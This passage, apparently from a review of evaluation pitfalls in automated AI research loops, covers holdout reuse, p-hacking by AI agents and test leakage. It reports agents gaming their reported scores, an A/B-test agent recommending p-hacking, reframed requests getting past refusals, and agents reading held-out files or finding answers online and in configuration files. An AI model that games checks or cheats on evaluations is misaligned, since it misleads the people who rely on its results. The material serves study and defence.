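The other approach is to judge results on data that the search has not used. The strictest form uses a fresh split for every round. Each score is then unbiased, because the candidate was proposed without any knowledge of those items, but the splits soon become tiny. If a loop divides 2,000 items among 100 rounds, each round gets 20, and the standard error of an accuracy near 50% rises from 1.1 points to 11. In the small experiment by Hu and Tang, loops with fresh items in every generation did not achieve a larger real gain. Sargsyan's system also uses disjoint splits and enforces them in software.

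When a method is scored repeatedly on the same evaluation data, its score can rise because the method is better or because it has fitted that data. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), OpenAI's Codex kept improving its score on a set of Quran recitation data long after Anthropic's Claude had stopped making progress, but the score alone could not show whether Codex had found a better algorithm or memorised more of the set. To help tell these apart, a researcher can keep a separate holdout set and score it only once, after the search.

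Shin's held-out quarters, on which one of the three forecasting methods failed, were a holdout of this kind. Shin collected them only after the search, so no agent could have queried them. This protection lasts for one use. If Shin had revised the failed method and scored it on the same 36 quarters again, those quarters would have become part of the search. Choosing Run 2 because it did best of the three on the holdout data would also be a mild form of selection. New holdout data for GDP forecasts accumulates at four quarters a year.

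A once-scored holdout also cannot stop a search that is going wrong. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Diff*, used three tiers of data to get an earlier warning:

- The proposer tries to improve a score on the optimization set, and the loop accepts or rejects changes by it.
- Every ten rounds, a gate compares the gain on the optimization set with the gain on an audit set. If the gap is too large, it restores the last version that passed. The proposer gets a standard notice without any audit scores.
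- A separate script scores the final version on a blind set once, after the run. Neither the proposer nor the gate ever uses that set.

The loops ran for 300 rounds on each of four tasks: pretraining a small language model, tuning one to follow instructions, tuning one for mathematics, and improving a prompt program. He and colleagues also tested two ways to make the proposals more varied, favouring rare types of change and rejecting near-copies of recent ones. The table gives averages over the four tasks. The last two columns show the gain on the audit or blind set as a share of the gain on the optimization set.

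| Loop | Reads audit set | Gain on optimization set (plain loop = 1) | Audit share | Blind share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain loop | No | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Return the best audited version | Every 10 rounds | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Audit gate | Every 10 rounds | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Varied proposals | No | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Varied proposals and audit gate | Every 10 rounds | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

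The gate helped, but varying the proposals helped slightly more and used no audit data. In the plain loop, the proposer edited different lines of code but kept making the same few types of change. On the pretraining task, 74% of the changes accepted by round 200 adjusted the learning-rate schedule or the optimizer's settings. Many were tiny, such as moving from 200 warm-up steps to 220, and improved the loop's own score without improving results on other text.

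The gate's repeated checks do not seem to have made the audit set less reliable. The blind share was 0.03 to 0.05 below the audit share in every row, including those where the loop never read the audit set. This fits the small amount of information that passed through the gate, which restored an earlier version about three times per run. Three reversals in 30 checks can happen in 4,060 ways, which is about 12 bits. Each check took 35 seconds, and the full method added about 1.4% to the running time on the instruction task. The problem seems to grow with time. In one longer run of 1,000 rounds on that task, the plain loop's audit share fell from 0.46 to 0.31, and the full method's fell from 0.80 to 0.74.

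These shares reflect differences between benchmarks as well as overfitting to particular items, because each tier uses a different benchmark. The mathematics loop, for example, optimized its score on grade-school word problems, but the audit used science questions and harder mathematics. A model could get better at word problems in general and still improve less on the other two. On the instruction task, the shares compare exam accuracy with win rates against a reference model, so a share of 1 has no special meaning.

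He and colleagues ran controls for this. Twelve changes from published recipes, all known to be good, averaged a share of 0.93, and eight changes designed only to raise the loop's score averaged 0.11. A random search on the same tasks reached shares of 0.74 to 0.81, although its gains were about half as large. The low shares therefore suggest that the plain loop found narrow improvements. A fresh sample of the same word problems would have shown how much of the loss came from reusing the items.

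### Confidence intervals after a search

A single holdout score has an uncertainty of its own, and choosing among several finalists on the holdout set adds another winner's curse. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, proposed a method called SIREN for this last stage. It starts after a prompt or program search has finished:

1. Freeze a shortlist of candidates from the search and collect evaluation items that the search never used.
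2. Split these items at random into two halves. Use the scores on one half to give each candidate a weight, with higher weights for better scores.
3. Compute the weighted average of the candidates' scores on the other half.
4. Repeat with new splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.
5. Estimate the uncertainty by randomly reweighting the items, taking into account that each item affects both the weights and the scores.

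The method is valid for large samples if the shortlist is fixed, the evaluation items are independent of the search, and the weights change smoothly with the scores. Picking the highest scorer breaks the last condition, because a change in one answer can switch the winner. In simulations with near-ties, the intervals for the highest scorer contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time. With smooth weights, they contained it between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time.

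Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, with eleven open-weight models and two search methods. The top scorer's reported results averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, while SIREN's averages stayed within 0.2 points of it. But that reference value is the expected score of SIREN's own weighted choice, which is a strange rule to deploy. At the setting they used, a candidate with 5 points higher accuracy gets only about 5% more weight. The reference value is therefore close to the shortlist's average score, and the best candidate should score higher.

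A fairer check compares each method with fresh-data results for its own selection rule. On this check, the top scorer's result was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN's by 0.24, and both were right about whether the search had beaten the default in 165 of 176 cases. This is probably because both used items the search had never seen. SIREN mainly contributes confidence intervals. It does not correct scores from the search itself. Zhang and colleagues leave fully open-ended search to future work.

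### Why ImageNet and Kaggle held up

Two studies found little sign that reusing public test sets had badly inflated results, as theory suggested it might after years of reuse by thousands of researchers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues followed the original procedure to build a new test set for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark. Models scored lower on the new images, but their ranking stayed much the same and improvements on the old set carried over. This suggests that the new images were slightly harder, rather than that reuse had caused overfitting. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final scores across more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and also found little overfitting.

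Blum and Hardt had found the same in one Kaggle competition on photo quality. After 200 teams had made 1,785 submissions, the public scores on 3,600 photos closely matched the private scores on 8,400 others.

Large test sets explain part of this. The ImageNet test set that researchers reused has 50,000 images. The random-guess attack would score only about 54% on a yes/no test of that size, even with 1,000 submissions. It would score 87% on a yes/no test of 100 items with 200 submissions.

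Reusing a test set is also less risky when the models are similar. If two models make mostly the same mistakes, chance raises or lowers their scores on a particular test set by similar amounts, so it has less effect on the difference between them. A thousand similar models therefore give far fewer independent chances of a lucky score than a thousand unrelated ones. In the photo competition, the scores of the top 50 submissions rose and fell together across random splits of the data, probably because they used related classifiers.

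The way people use a test set may also limit overfitting. Blum and Hardt point out that analysts who only check whether a new version scores well above their previous best are in effect running the Ladder. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) explores compression as a reason the gap between validation scores and performance on new data stays small when AI research agents query one validation set many times. A short description of a method has little room for details about particular test items.

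Some of this carries over to automated loops. Their candidates are usually rewrites of the current version and may share some of its luck, but that did not prevent the large inflation in Hu and Tang's loops with 16 reused items. Loops also resemble the attacker more than a careful analyst, because they accept tiny gains and read every score in the log.

*AIRA_2* (2026) also offers some evidence from agents on MLE-bench, a benchmark made from Kaggle competitions. It cites an earlier experiment in which choosing the final submission by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. The paper attributes the gap to agents gaming the scores they report and to overfitting from reuse of the validation set. The figure probably overstates the damage, because choosing by test score also favors submissions that were lucky on the test set, which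 would raise the share of medals even if the validation scores were unbiased.

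## Trying many analyses until one is significant

A loop can produce a false finding even when it tests only one hypothesis, because there is usually more than one reasonable way to test it. Suppose a company changes its website and wants to know whether visitors now use it more. An analyst can count visits, minutes or purchases, look at different weeks, and keep or drop visitors who behave unusually. Methodologists call these choices researcher degrees of freedom. P-hacking means trying one analysis after another until a p-value falls below the threshold, then reporting only that analysis.

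Three metrics, four time windows and three exclusion rules make 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 analyses. If the change has no effect and the analyses are independent, the chance that at least one of them is significant at the 5% level is

1 − 0.95³⁶ ≈ 0.84

Analyses of the same dataset overlap, which usually lowers this figure. If all 36 analyses always agree, they amount to a single test, with a 5% chance of a false positive. For one-sided tests with normally distributed test statistics, the chance of at least one false positive is about 42% if every pair of statistics has a correlation of 0.5. At a correlation of 0.9, it is about 16%, still about three times the rate for a single test.

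A reader who knew about all 36 analyses could correct for them, but a p-hacked report includes only one. The problem can also arise without intent to deceive. An analyst who looks at the data and then runs a single sensible test might have run a different one if the data had looked different. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this the garden of forking paths in 2013.

### Agents disagree about the same data

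AI agents can analyze the same data in different ways even when nobody asks them for a particular result. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading data for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Each agent worked alone on the same six hypotheses about how the market had changed. A typical first analysis took 53 minutes and cost about $3.

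One hypothesis was that daily trading volume had changed. The 90 agents that measured volume in dollars found growth of about 6.1% a year, and the 60 that counted shares found a decline of about 4.6%. Both results can be right, since the price of a share rose over the decade. The agents disagreed because the instructions did not define how to measure volume. The instructions did define how to measure the gap between the best buying and selling prices, and all 150 agents found that it had decreased, with similar estimates.

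The model also affected which method an agent chose. To judge market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 used autocorrelation, while every agent running Claude Opus 4.6 used the variance ratio. A user who switches models may therefore change the analysis without noticing.

Written reviews from other AI agents did not reduce the spread of the estimates. Showing the agents the five highest-rated papers reduced it by 80% to 99% among agents that settled on the same type of measure, although the spread grew on two of the six hypotheses. Gao and Xiao attribute the convergence to imitation, so agreement among agents that have read each other's work is weak evidence that they are right. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports the same pattern from a pilot study with this design.

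Although none of these agents was trying to get a significant result, anyone who collects many such reports can pick the one whose answer suits them best.

### Asking for a particular answer

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, measured how far a prompt can push the conclusion. They used three datasets, each with one hypothesis and a fixed quantity to estimate. The hypotheses concerned red cards for dark-skinned soccer players, the effect of AI help on programming time, and television news and political views. Four language models analyzed each dataset under five prompts:

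- the hypothesis is implausible;
- a neutral description;
- the hypothesis is plausible;
- look for supporting analyses within conventional practice;
- search for support in the manner of p-hacking.

Across 4,946 runs, the share of analyses supporting the hypothesis rose by 34 percentage points on television news and by 66 on programming from the first prompt to the last. Just calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible had a modest effect.

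A separate AI auditor read the record of each run and rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results or a missing measure of uncertainty. It rejected 57% of the runs with the p-hacking prompt, compared with 23% of the neutral ones. The conclusions of the runs that passed still varied with the prompt. An auditor that judges each analysis separately will pass a defensible one, even if the agent chose it from many for its result.

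The evidence on prompts that only state a belief is mixed. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that giving agents different personas was enough to make them reach different and often opposite conclusions from the same data. On an immigration dataset that 42 human teams had analyzed, the agents reproduced 72% of the gap between human researchers with different ideologies.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) found no such effect. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each completed 20 independent runs testing whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already tested on the same data. Agents prompted with an anti-immigration view changed their methods, but their overall estimates and final verdicts did not shift. The wording of the personas may explain the difference between the two studies.

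When the prompt explicitly told Claude Code to look for supporting findings, the share of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. Its estimates stayed essentially the same, so a check on the estimates alone would have missed the problem. The agent had left out the rule for turning a set of estimates into a verdict. Under the neutral prompt, an average Claude Code run produced 53 estimates, and roughly ten of them were significant in the direction of the hypothesis. An agent could cite those ten as support and ignore the rest.

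With a neutral prompt, both agents produced estimates that were mostly close to those of the human teams. Most of the agents' confidence intervals included zero, as did most of the human teams'.

Agents in regular use have users who want good news. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta employees with A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to random groups of people and compare the results. In "a number of sessions", the agent recommended p-hacking, such as removing the readings from unfavorable days. The report doesn't give a rate, so we can't tell how common this is.

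Some users asked for p-hacking outright. One asked whether any of the 22 seven-day periods in a 28-day test gave a significant result. Another named a date whose removal would make the result significant and asked for valid reasons to remove it. Prompts like these occasionally worked. According to Daley and colleagues, *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?* (Samuel Asher and colleagues, 2026) found that reframing a request in this way can get past an agent's refusal to p-hack.

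In Meta's system, ordinary code computes every number and the language model only chooses which analysis to run. That prevents invented figures but not p-hacking, because each figure can be correct while the choice among them is biased. An extra comparison used to take an analyst some time and now takes seconds. Meta therefore audits finished sessions for searches across metrics and time windows, exclusions added afterwards, and tests that users extended after seeing the results. The audit allows free exploration when someone is looking for a bug, but a decision to launch should rest on the metrics, success criteria and duration the team fixed before the test.

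### The effect of a 5% rule

It is hard to measure how many of an agent's positive findings are false when the truth is unknown, so *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) used simulated data. Each agent received 700 months of returns on an invented asset and eight candidate predictors, at most one of which helped to predict the returns. The agent could try various models and then had to say whether its forecast would beat one that used the average of past returns.

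In 110 of the samples, no series had any predictive value. Claude Opus 5.5 claimed success in 34% of these, GPT-6.1 Sol in 16%, GPT-6.1 Terra in 44%, and Qwen3-32B, an open model, in 35%. A conventional regression test with a correction for multiple testing gave a false positive in 8%. An analyst who tested the eight series separately at the 5% level and reported the best one without correction would claim success in 39% of typical samples of this kind. Three of the four agents had rates close to this. The instructions set no significance level, so the agents did not violate them.

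Opus and Terra also detected more real predictors than the test, but mainly because they accepted weaker evidence. When Liu loosened the test until it produced as many false claims as each agent, none of the three commercial agents clearly outperformed it, and Qwen did clearly worse.

Liu then added one sentence to the commercial agents' instructions, telling them to claim success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, taking into account every specification they had tried. The table shows how often each agent claimed success, in percent. The real predictor explains 1% of the variation in returns, so it is hard to find. Liu reran Sol and Terra without the rule because OpenAI might have updated the models since the first experiment.

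| Agent | No real predictor, without rule | No real predictor, with rule | Real predictor, without rule | Real predictor, with rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34 | 3 | 74 | 45 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 0 | 59 | 6 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41 | 1 | 71 | 15 |

The sentence nearly eliminated false claims, but it also eliminated many true ones. A stricter standard inevitably loses some true claims, and Opus lost about as many as the standard requires, since a conventional test with a similar false positive rate would detect about 39% of the real predictors. Sol and Terra lost more than they had to. They detected 6% and 15%, while a test with a false positive rate of only 1% would still detect about 25%. They had been told to work at 5% but were far stricter in practice, possibly because the sentence did not say how to account for the specifications they had tried.

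The verdicts also depended on a sentence in the prompt about earlier research. Opus claimed success in 61% of samples when told that prior studies indicated a real signal, and in 32% when told that a signal was very unlikely. For Terra the figures were 87% and 34%. Part of this shift may be reasonable, because a forecaster who trusts earlier research needs less new evidence. But the optimistic sentence also led to more claims of success in samples without a real predictor.

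Rerunning an agent is another degree of freedom in the analysis. Two runs of the same commercial agent on the same data reached different conclusions 12% to 20% of the time, so a user who dislikes a negative conclusion may get a positive one by running the agent again.

Liu suggests having separate code, instead of the agent, make the final judgment. The agent submits a forecast, and the code applies a test fixed in advance to later data that the agent has not seen. In an exploratory check, this produced at most 5% false claims and detected 25% to 28% of the real predictors. That is better than Sol and Terra did with the extra sentence, but worse than Opus.

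### Preregistration

Preregistration fixes the test in advance. Before collecting any data, the researcher deposits a dated record of the hypothesis, outcome measure, exclusion rules and analysis. In the example with 36 analyses, the researcher would specify one as the test. They could still run the other 35, but would have to report them as exploratory, meaning that the results can suggest new hypotheses but not confirm them.

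Preregistration became common in psychology after many published findings failed to replicate. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) notes that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than others. This would be expected if preregistration reduces p-hacking, but researchers who preregister may also differ in other ways.

Vaccaro argues that experiments on AI agents need preregistration too, such as studies of how agents negotiate or make moral choices. These experiments have all the usual degrees of freedom and many new ones. Vaccaro lists 31, in seven groups:

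| Group | What a researcher can adjust until the result looks right |
| --- | --- |
| Agent selection | model family; model version; settings such as temperature and random seed; limits on tokens, turns and time; fine-tuned or base model |
| Agent environment | memory; tools; placement of instructions in system or user messages; number and roles of agents; timing and batching of requests |
| Prompt | wording; worked examples; length of context; retrieved documents; order of instructions |
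| Experimental design | tasks; scenarios or items; number of samples per condition |
| Processing of responses | rules for coding answers; treatment of refusals; criteria for a valid answer; retries |
| Analysis | definition of the outcome; way of averaging; statistical test; control variables; number of metrics tested; exclusion of outliers |
| Reporting | leaving out models or prompts that disagree; presenting exploration as a planned test; hiding pilot studies |

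To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. The experiment had 2,430 versions, which combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. The measured effect ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1, compared with a usual range of 0.3 to 0.6 for people. Some of this variation may be real, since models and questions can differ in how much anchoring they produce. But a paper that reported only three models, chosen for their results, would still misleadingly suggest a general effect.

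Vaccaro's template asks for the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, and the rules for refusals and invalid answers. Researchers who want to check whether a result holds across several models or prompts must list all of them beforehand and report every result.

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* uses agents to sample and record many plausible analyses. It defines an m-value as the probability that an analysis path would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. A low m-value means that most plausible analyses would have given a weaker result. A claim with a high m-value can still be false, because all the analyses use the same data, which may support the claim by chance.

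Ordinary preregistration is less effective when the data comes from a language model. A plan for a survey restricts the researcher because the answers do not exist yet. But a language model is always available, so a researcher can try fifty prompts, find one that gives the desired result, register it as the plan and then run it again. The study would look properly preregistered even though the researcher already knew what result to expect. Vaccaro's template therefore includes a question about how many prompts and models the researcher tried in pilot tests. Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can lie about this, but expects a public record to make lying riskier.

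Economist John Horton and his colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the cost of human studies used to limit how many versions a researcher could try, and that without that cost, preregistration has to set the limit.

### Preregistering for the next language model

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to restore the missing restriction. Their protocol is for studies in which a language model produces or labels the data:

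1. Develop the prompts, settings and analysis on current models.
2. Preregister all of them, together with precise criteria for which future models are eligible.
3. Wait until a company releases an eligible model.
4. Run the registered analysis on the first such model and report the result.

The researcher cannot test anything on a model that does not exist yet. The protocol also relies on the observation that prompts pushing one model towards the desired answer often fail on the next model.

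Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In one, models classified 100 peer reviews from 2020 as AI-written or not, and the true share of AI-written reviews was presumably zero. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories, which should be the second day about half the time. The team tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on up to 20 models. They counted a combination as a successful hack if it labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day in at least 53% of pairs.

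The hack disappeared on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and in 32 of 44 for the diaries. Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol, preregistering the experiment on March 25, 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Only one of the seven combinations that had worked on the previous model still worked on Grok 4.20.

The 53% threshold for the diaries is so low that many of these hacks were probably luck. Tossing a coin for each of the 100 pairs would give 53 or more heads about 31% of the time, and a significant result would take 59. Across all the usable results that Thomas and colleagues report for this task, 24% reached the threshold. After a successful hack, the next model reached it in only 27% of cases. The experiment therefore shows that a lucky result on one model seldom recurs on the next, but it provides little evidence about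 prompts with a strong and consistent bias. In the review task, hacks did carry over to some extent. There, 12% of all results crossed the threshold, compared with 26% of those that followed a successful hack.

The protocol did not make real effects harder to find. When the team built diary samples with a true difference, a test on the next model confirmed it about as often as a repeat on the same model did. The main drawback is the wait, which would have been a median of about ten days for a researcher who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026. A loop that runs a hundred experiments a night could not wait that long after each one, but it could for the few claims meant for publication.

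Using a newer model without registering first would not give the same protection, because the researcher could search for a new hack. Four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked with at least one of the 11 combinations. A researcher could also register many plans in private and publish only the one that works. Registries try to limit this by blocking near-duplicates or by making every plan public after a delay.

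The protocol also does not help when a chance pattern is in a fixed dataset. In Liu's samples without a real predictor, a newer agent would find the same misleading series in the same 700 months. In such cases, a registered analysis needs new data, such as the forecasts for later quarters that Shin collected after the search had ended.

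## Leakage of test information into the experiment

Most loops have no new data, such as Shin's later quarters, to test on. They must use existing data, so the test is clean only if that data is kept separate from everything that shapes the result. Protocol leakage breaks this separation. It differs from overfitting to selection-set scores, which the protocol allows the loop to see. Leakage exposes information that the protocol forbids, and this can include much more than a score. The information may come from a file, a web page, a training record that resembles a test record, or the language model's memory.

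### Related records on both sides of a split

*The Safeguards Have to Run* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a research program built from language models that ran its own experiments on live recordings of the band Goose. The goal was a system that could name a song while the band was still playing it. One classifier had to decide whether two recordings were performances of the same song. The program paired recordings and split the pairs at random between training and testing. Its report showed a clean split because no pair appeared in both sets. But the same performance could appear in both, paired with one recording in training and another in testing.

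Suppose a classifier is trained to tell whether two performances are of the same song. There are 100 performances, which make 4,950 pairs, and a random 80% of the pairs go to training. Before it is tested on performances A and C, the classifier has trained on about 78 other pairs that contain A and about 78 that contain C. It can score well by recognizing these two recordings, without learning what makes two performances the same song. If the training data labels A and B as the same song, and B and C as the same song, those labels also imply that A and C match.

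To fix this, the experimenter divides the performances first, then makes pairs within each set. With 80 performances for training and 20 for testing, this gives 3,160 training pairs and 190 test pairs. The other 1,600 pairs mix a training performance with a test performance, so the experimenter has to discard them. The test set is much smaller, but it contains no recording that the classifier was trained on. The 190 test pairs also share performances with each other, so the experimenter cannot calculate a p-value as if they were independent. When Meiklejohn's program corrected its split, the classifier's reported score fell, though some useful signal remained.

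The right unit for splitting the data depends on the claim. Splitting by performance tests whether the classifier works on new performances of songs in its training data, as a song guesser must. A claim about songs outside the training data would require a split by song.

### Preprocessing fitted on all the data

Test information can also leak into an experiment when a program selects features before splitting the data. Suppose a dataset has 100 rows, with labels set by coin tosses and 10,000 random yes/no features. A program looks for the feature that agrees with the labels most often and finds one that matches on about 69 rows by chance. It then sets aside 20 rows for testing. The feature will also match about 69% of the test labels, because the program used those rows to select it. If the program had selected a feature using only the other 80 rows, its expected test accuracy would have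 been 50%.

Filling in missing values can have a similar effect if the program estimates them from the training and test rows together. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* describes this error in a prominent study on predicting civil wars. Two other studies incorrectly reused a dataset with filled-in values, and a fourth used predictors that were stand-ins for the outcome. All four had reported that complex machine learning models beat logistic regression, a much older method. After correction, the complex models were not substantively better. The researchers found these errors by examining the code, and reading the papers alone would not have revealed them.

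The civil war cases are part of a larger survey that predates today's research loops. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. Their latest count, from May 2024, is 648 papers in 30 fields. In one review of legal research, 156 of 171 papers had such problems. The survey covers only fields where someone looked for errors and found them, so it doesn't measure how common leakage is in science overall. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan call their total of about 650 papers a vast underestimate. They also count test sets that don't represent the population of interest, a serious flaw but not leakage as defined here. A paper with leakage can still have reached the right conclusion.

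### Future information in a forecast

Researchers often test a forecasting method on past periods because waiting for new outcomes takes too long. Each forecast should use only what was known on its date. A feature such as "today's price as a share of this year's highest price" breaks this rule if the program computes it from a table of the whole year, because its value in March would then already reflect a peak in October.

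*EvoQuantLab* (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) adds a check for leakage of future data to a loop that searches for trading signals. The software computes each feature from the data up to some date, then again with later data added. If any of the earlier values change, the feature used future data. This catches faulty feature code but not revisions already in the dataset. If the dataset contains a corrected growth figure published a year later, both computations will use that figure and give the same values.

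Leakage is harder to control when forecasting agents search the web. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took 393 Metaculus forecasting questions whose answers were already known. For each question, they retrieved about 100 pages using Google's date filter, with the cutoff set to the day the question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained later information that strongly suggested the answer, and for 41%, at least one page revealed it outright. With DuckDuckGo's filter, the figures were 81% and 55%.

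The date filter fails for several reasons. A database of missile tests first published in 2017 passed a 2021 cutoff, although its owners kept adding launches until 2023. The page for a 2016 article included a box of related articles that mentioned a launch in December 2023. Some pages give the wrong date for their last update. Omissions can also reveal information, as when a timeline of US-Iran conflict up to 2025 mentions no war.

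El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect by giving a language model different sets of these pages and comparing its Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.24 with pages free of later information, no better than without any pages. It scored about 0.11 with the pages that leaked most. This result is close to a worst case because the test used only the 93 questions for which a page revealed the answer, and the model received the leaking pages without the harmless ones.

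Stricter filtering greatly reduces leakage but does not eliminate it. *OracleProto* (2026) audited 10,000 search results that had passed a content filter and found that 1.37% still stated a fact from after the cutoff. If such results were spread evenly, a forecaster who read 50 results would have about a 50% chance of seeing at least one. Not every later fact reveals the answer, however.

### Direct reading of held-out files

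After the trouble with the pairs, Meiklejohn restarted the project under a written method that reserved all 25 recordings of five songs for one final test. The program opened 22 of them while it was still choosing its method. A label in a data file marked the recordings as reserved, but nothing stopped the program from reading them. The 22 recordings then became development data and could no longer provide an independent test.

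Old files caused another leak. Meiklejohn had told the program to delete everything from the first attempt, but 1,120 generated files remained in shared storage, and a later notebook used 131 of them to calculate a cutoff. Removing those 131 changed the cutoff only slightly. The damage from a leak depends on what the files contain, and leaked test labels could have produced a perfect score.

An agent in *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, could not generate the synthetic data it needed, so it searched the file system and copied a folder from another run. Answers can also be in places the experimenter has forgotten. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tests AI agents on security puzzles in which the solution is a secret string. It discovered that agents had found one of these strings in a configuration file. Experimenters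 can detect whether a method has read the test labels by making some of them wrong on purpose, because a method that has not seen the labels cannot predict the errors. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) did this with AI scientist systems.

### Answers in the model's training data

Test answers can leak into an experiment through a language model's weights if the model was trained on text that contains them. This leak happens before the research loop starts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines this problem in a benchmark of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. The bugs, their fixes and the discussions about them are all public.

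OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about what they remembered of each problem. GPT-5 had the full solution and up to 15 turns with each model. A separate model judged how much specific information the answers revealed, and for the strongest cases another check made sure that GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini recited a new search pattern and the line numbers of the change. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

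This shows that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how many points memory added to their scores. The audit also found flawed tests or descriptions in 59.4% of 138 problems that an earlier model often failed. That figure doesn't measure leakage, but such flaws can give an advantage to models that have seen the problem. Some tests require a function name or parameter that the problem statement never mentions, so a correct fix fails unless it happens to match the original programmers' choice. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning mentioned the parameter missing from the problem statement and roughly which release had introduced it.

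OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same probing found fewer and milder cases. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, the best scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that benchmark too.

In forecasting, this kind of memory produces look-ahead bias. A model trained on text up to 2023 may "predict" a share price in 2020 because it has read what happened. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, describe such a forecast as

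forecast = m + γLε

Here m is the best forecast from the information available at the time, and ε is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted. L is how much of the outcome the model has memorized and γ is how much it uses that memory, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's expected squared error is (1 − γL)² times that of m. If γL is 0.3, the expected squared error in a test on past data falls by about half, without any improvement in forecasting.

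To measure L, Gao and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, a company's name and a date, and asked whether its share price went "up" or "down" that day, with "unknown" as a third option. For Kodak, whose shares soared in July 2020 after news of a government loan, the model assigned a probability of 99.99% to "up". It assigned at least 95% probability to a direction in about 23% of cases between 2012 and 2023. In 2024, after its training data ended, the combined probability of "up" and "down" never exceeded 0.01%.

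The model's ratings of 91,357 news headlines also predicted the next day's returns better where this recall was stronger. An increase of one standard deviation in recall strengthened the relationship between ratings and returns by about a third. The effect disappeared in 2024, but this is weak evidence of leakage because recall was near zero for every company that year, leaving little variation to test. The effect might instead arise because heavily covered events are easier both to remember and to predict from a headline. The directions the model recalled from the date alone predicted returns too, which is more convincing evidence because the model had no headline to reason from.

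*DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison, using twelve small language models trained from scratch with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. When the model with the previous year's cutoff rated each year's headlines, a simulated trading strategy had a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 3.20. When the 2024 model rated all the headlines, the ratio rose to 3.65. Leakage therefore inflated the result, but most of the measured performance remained without it. Larger models may memorize more. The DatedGPT models have only 1.3 billion parameters each, and each took about 2,000 hours of computing on a single graphics processor. Strict cutoffs are therefore practical for small models, but very expensive for the kind that runs a research loop.

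### Answers found online during the run

An agent with internet access can find answers that its model never memorized. CAISI calls this solution contamination, a term that also covers answers left in the test environment. CAISI searched its old logs with an AI tool, and people confirmed the cases of successful cheating. On Cybench, a set of security puzzles from past competitions, GPT-5 solved three challenges and o3 solved one by finding published walkthroughs or answers. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice looked up a newer version of the code that already included the bug fix.

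In their overview of these findings, Hamin and Edelman report a success of this kind in 0.3% of Cybench logs and 0.1% of SWE-bench Verified logs. Both figures are lower bounds, since the tool may have missed some cases. Such rates barely affect an average score, but if each attempt had a 0.3% chance of finding the answer, a loop with 200 attempts would have a 45% chance of finding it at least once.

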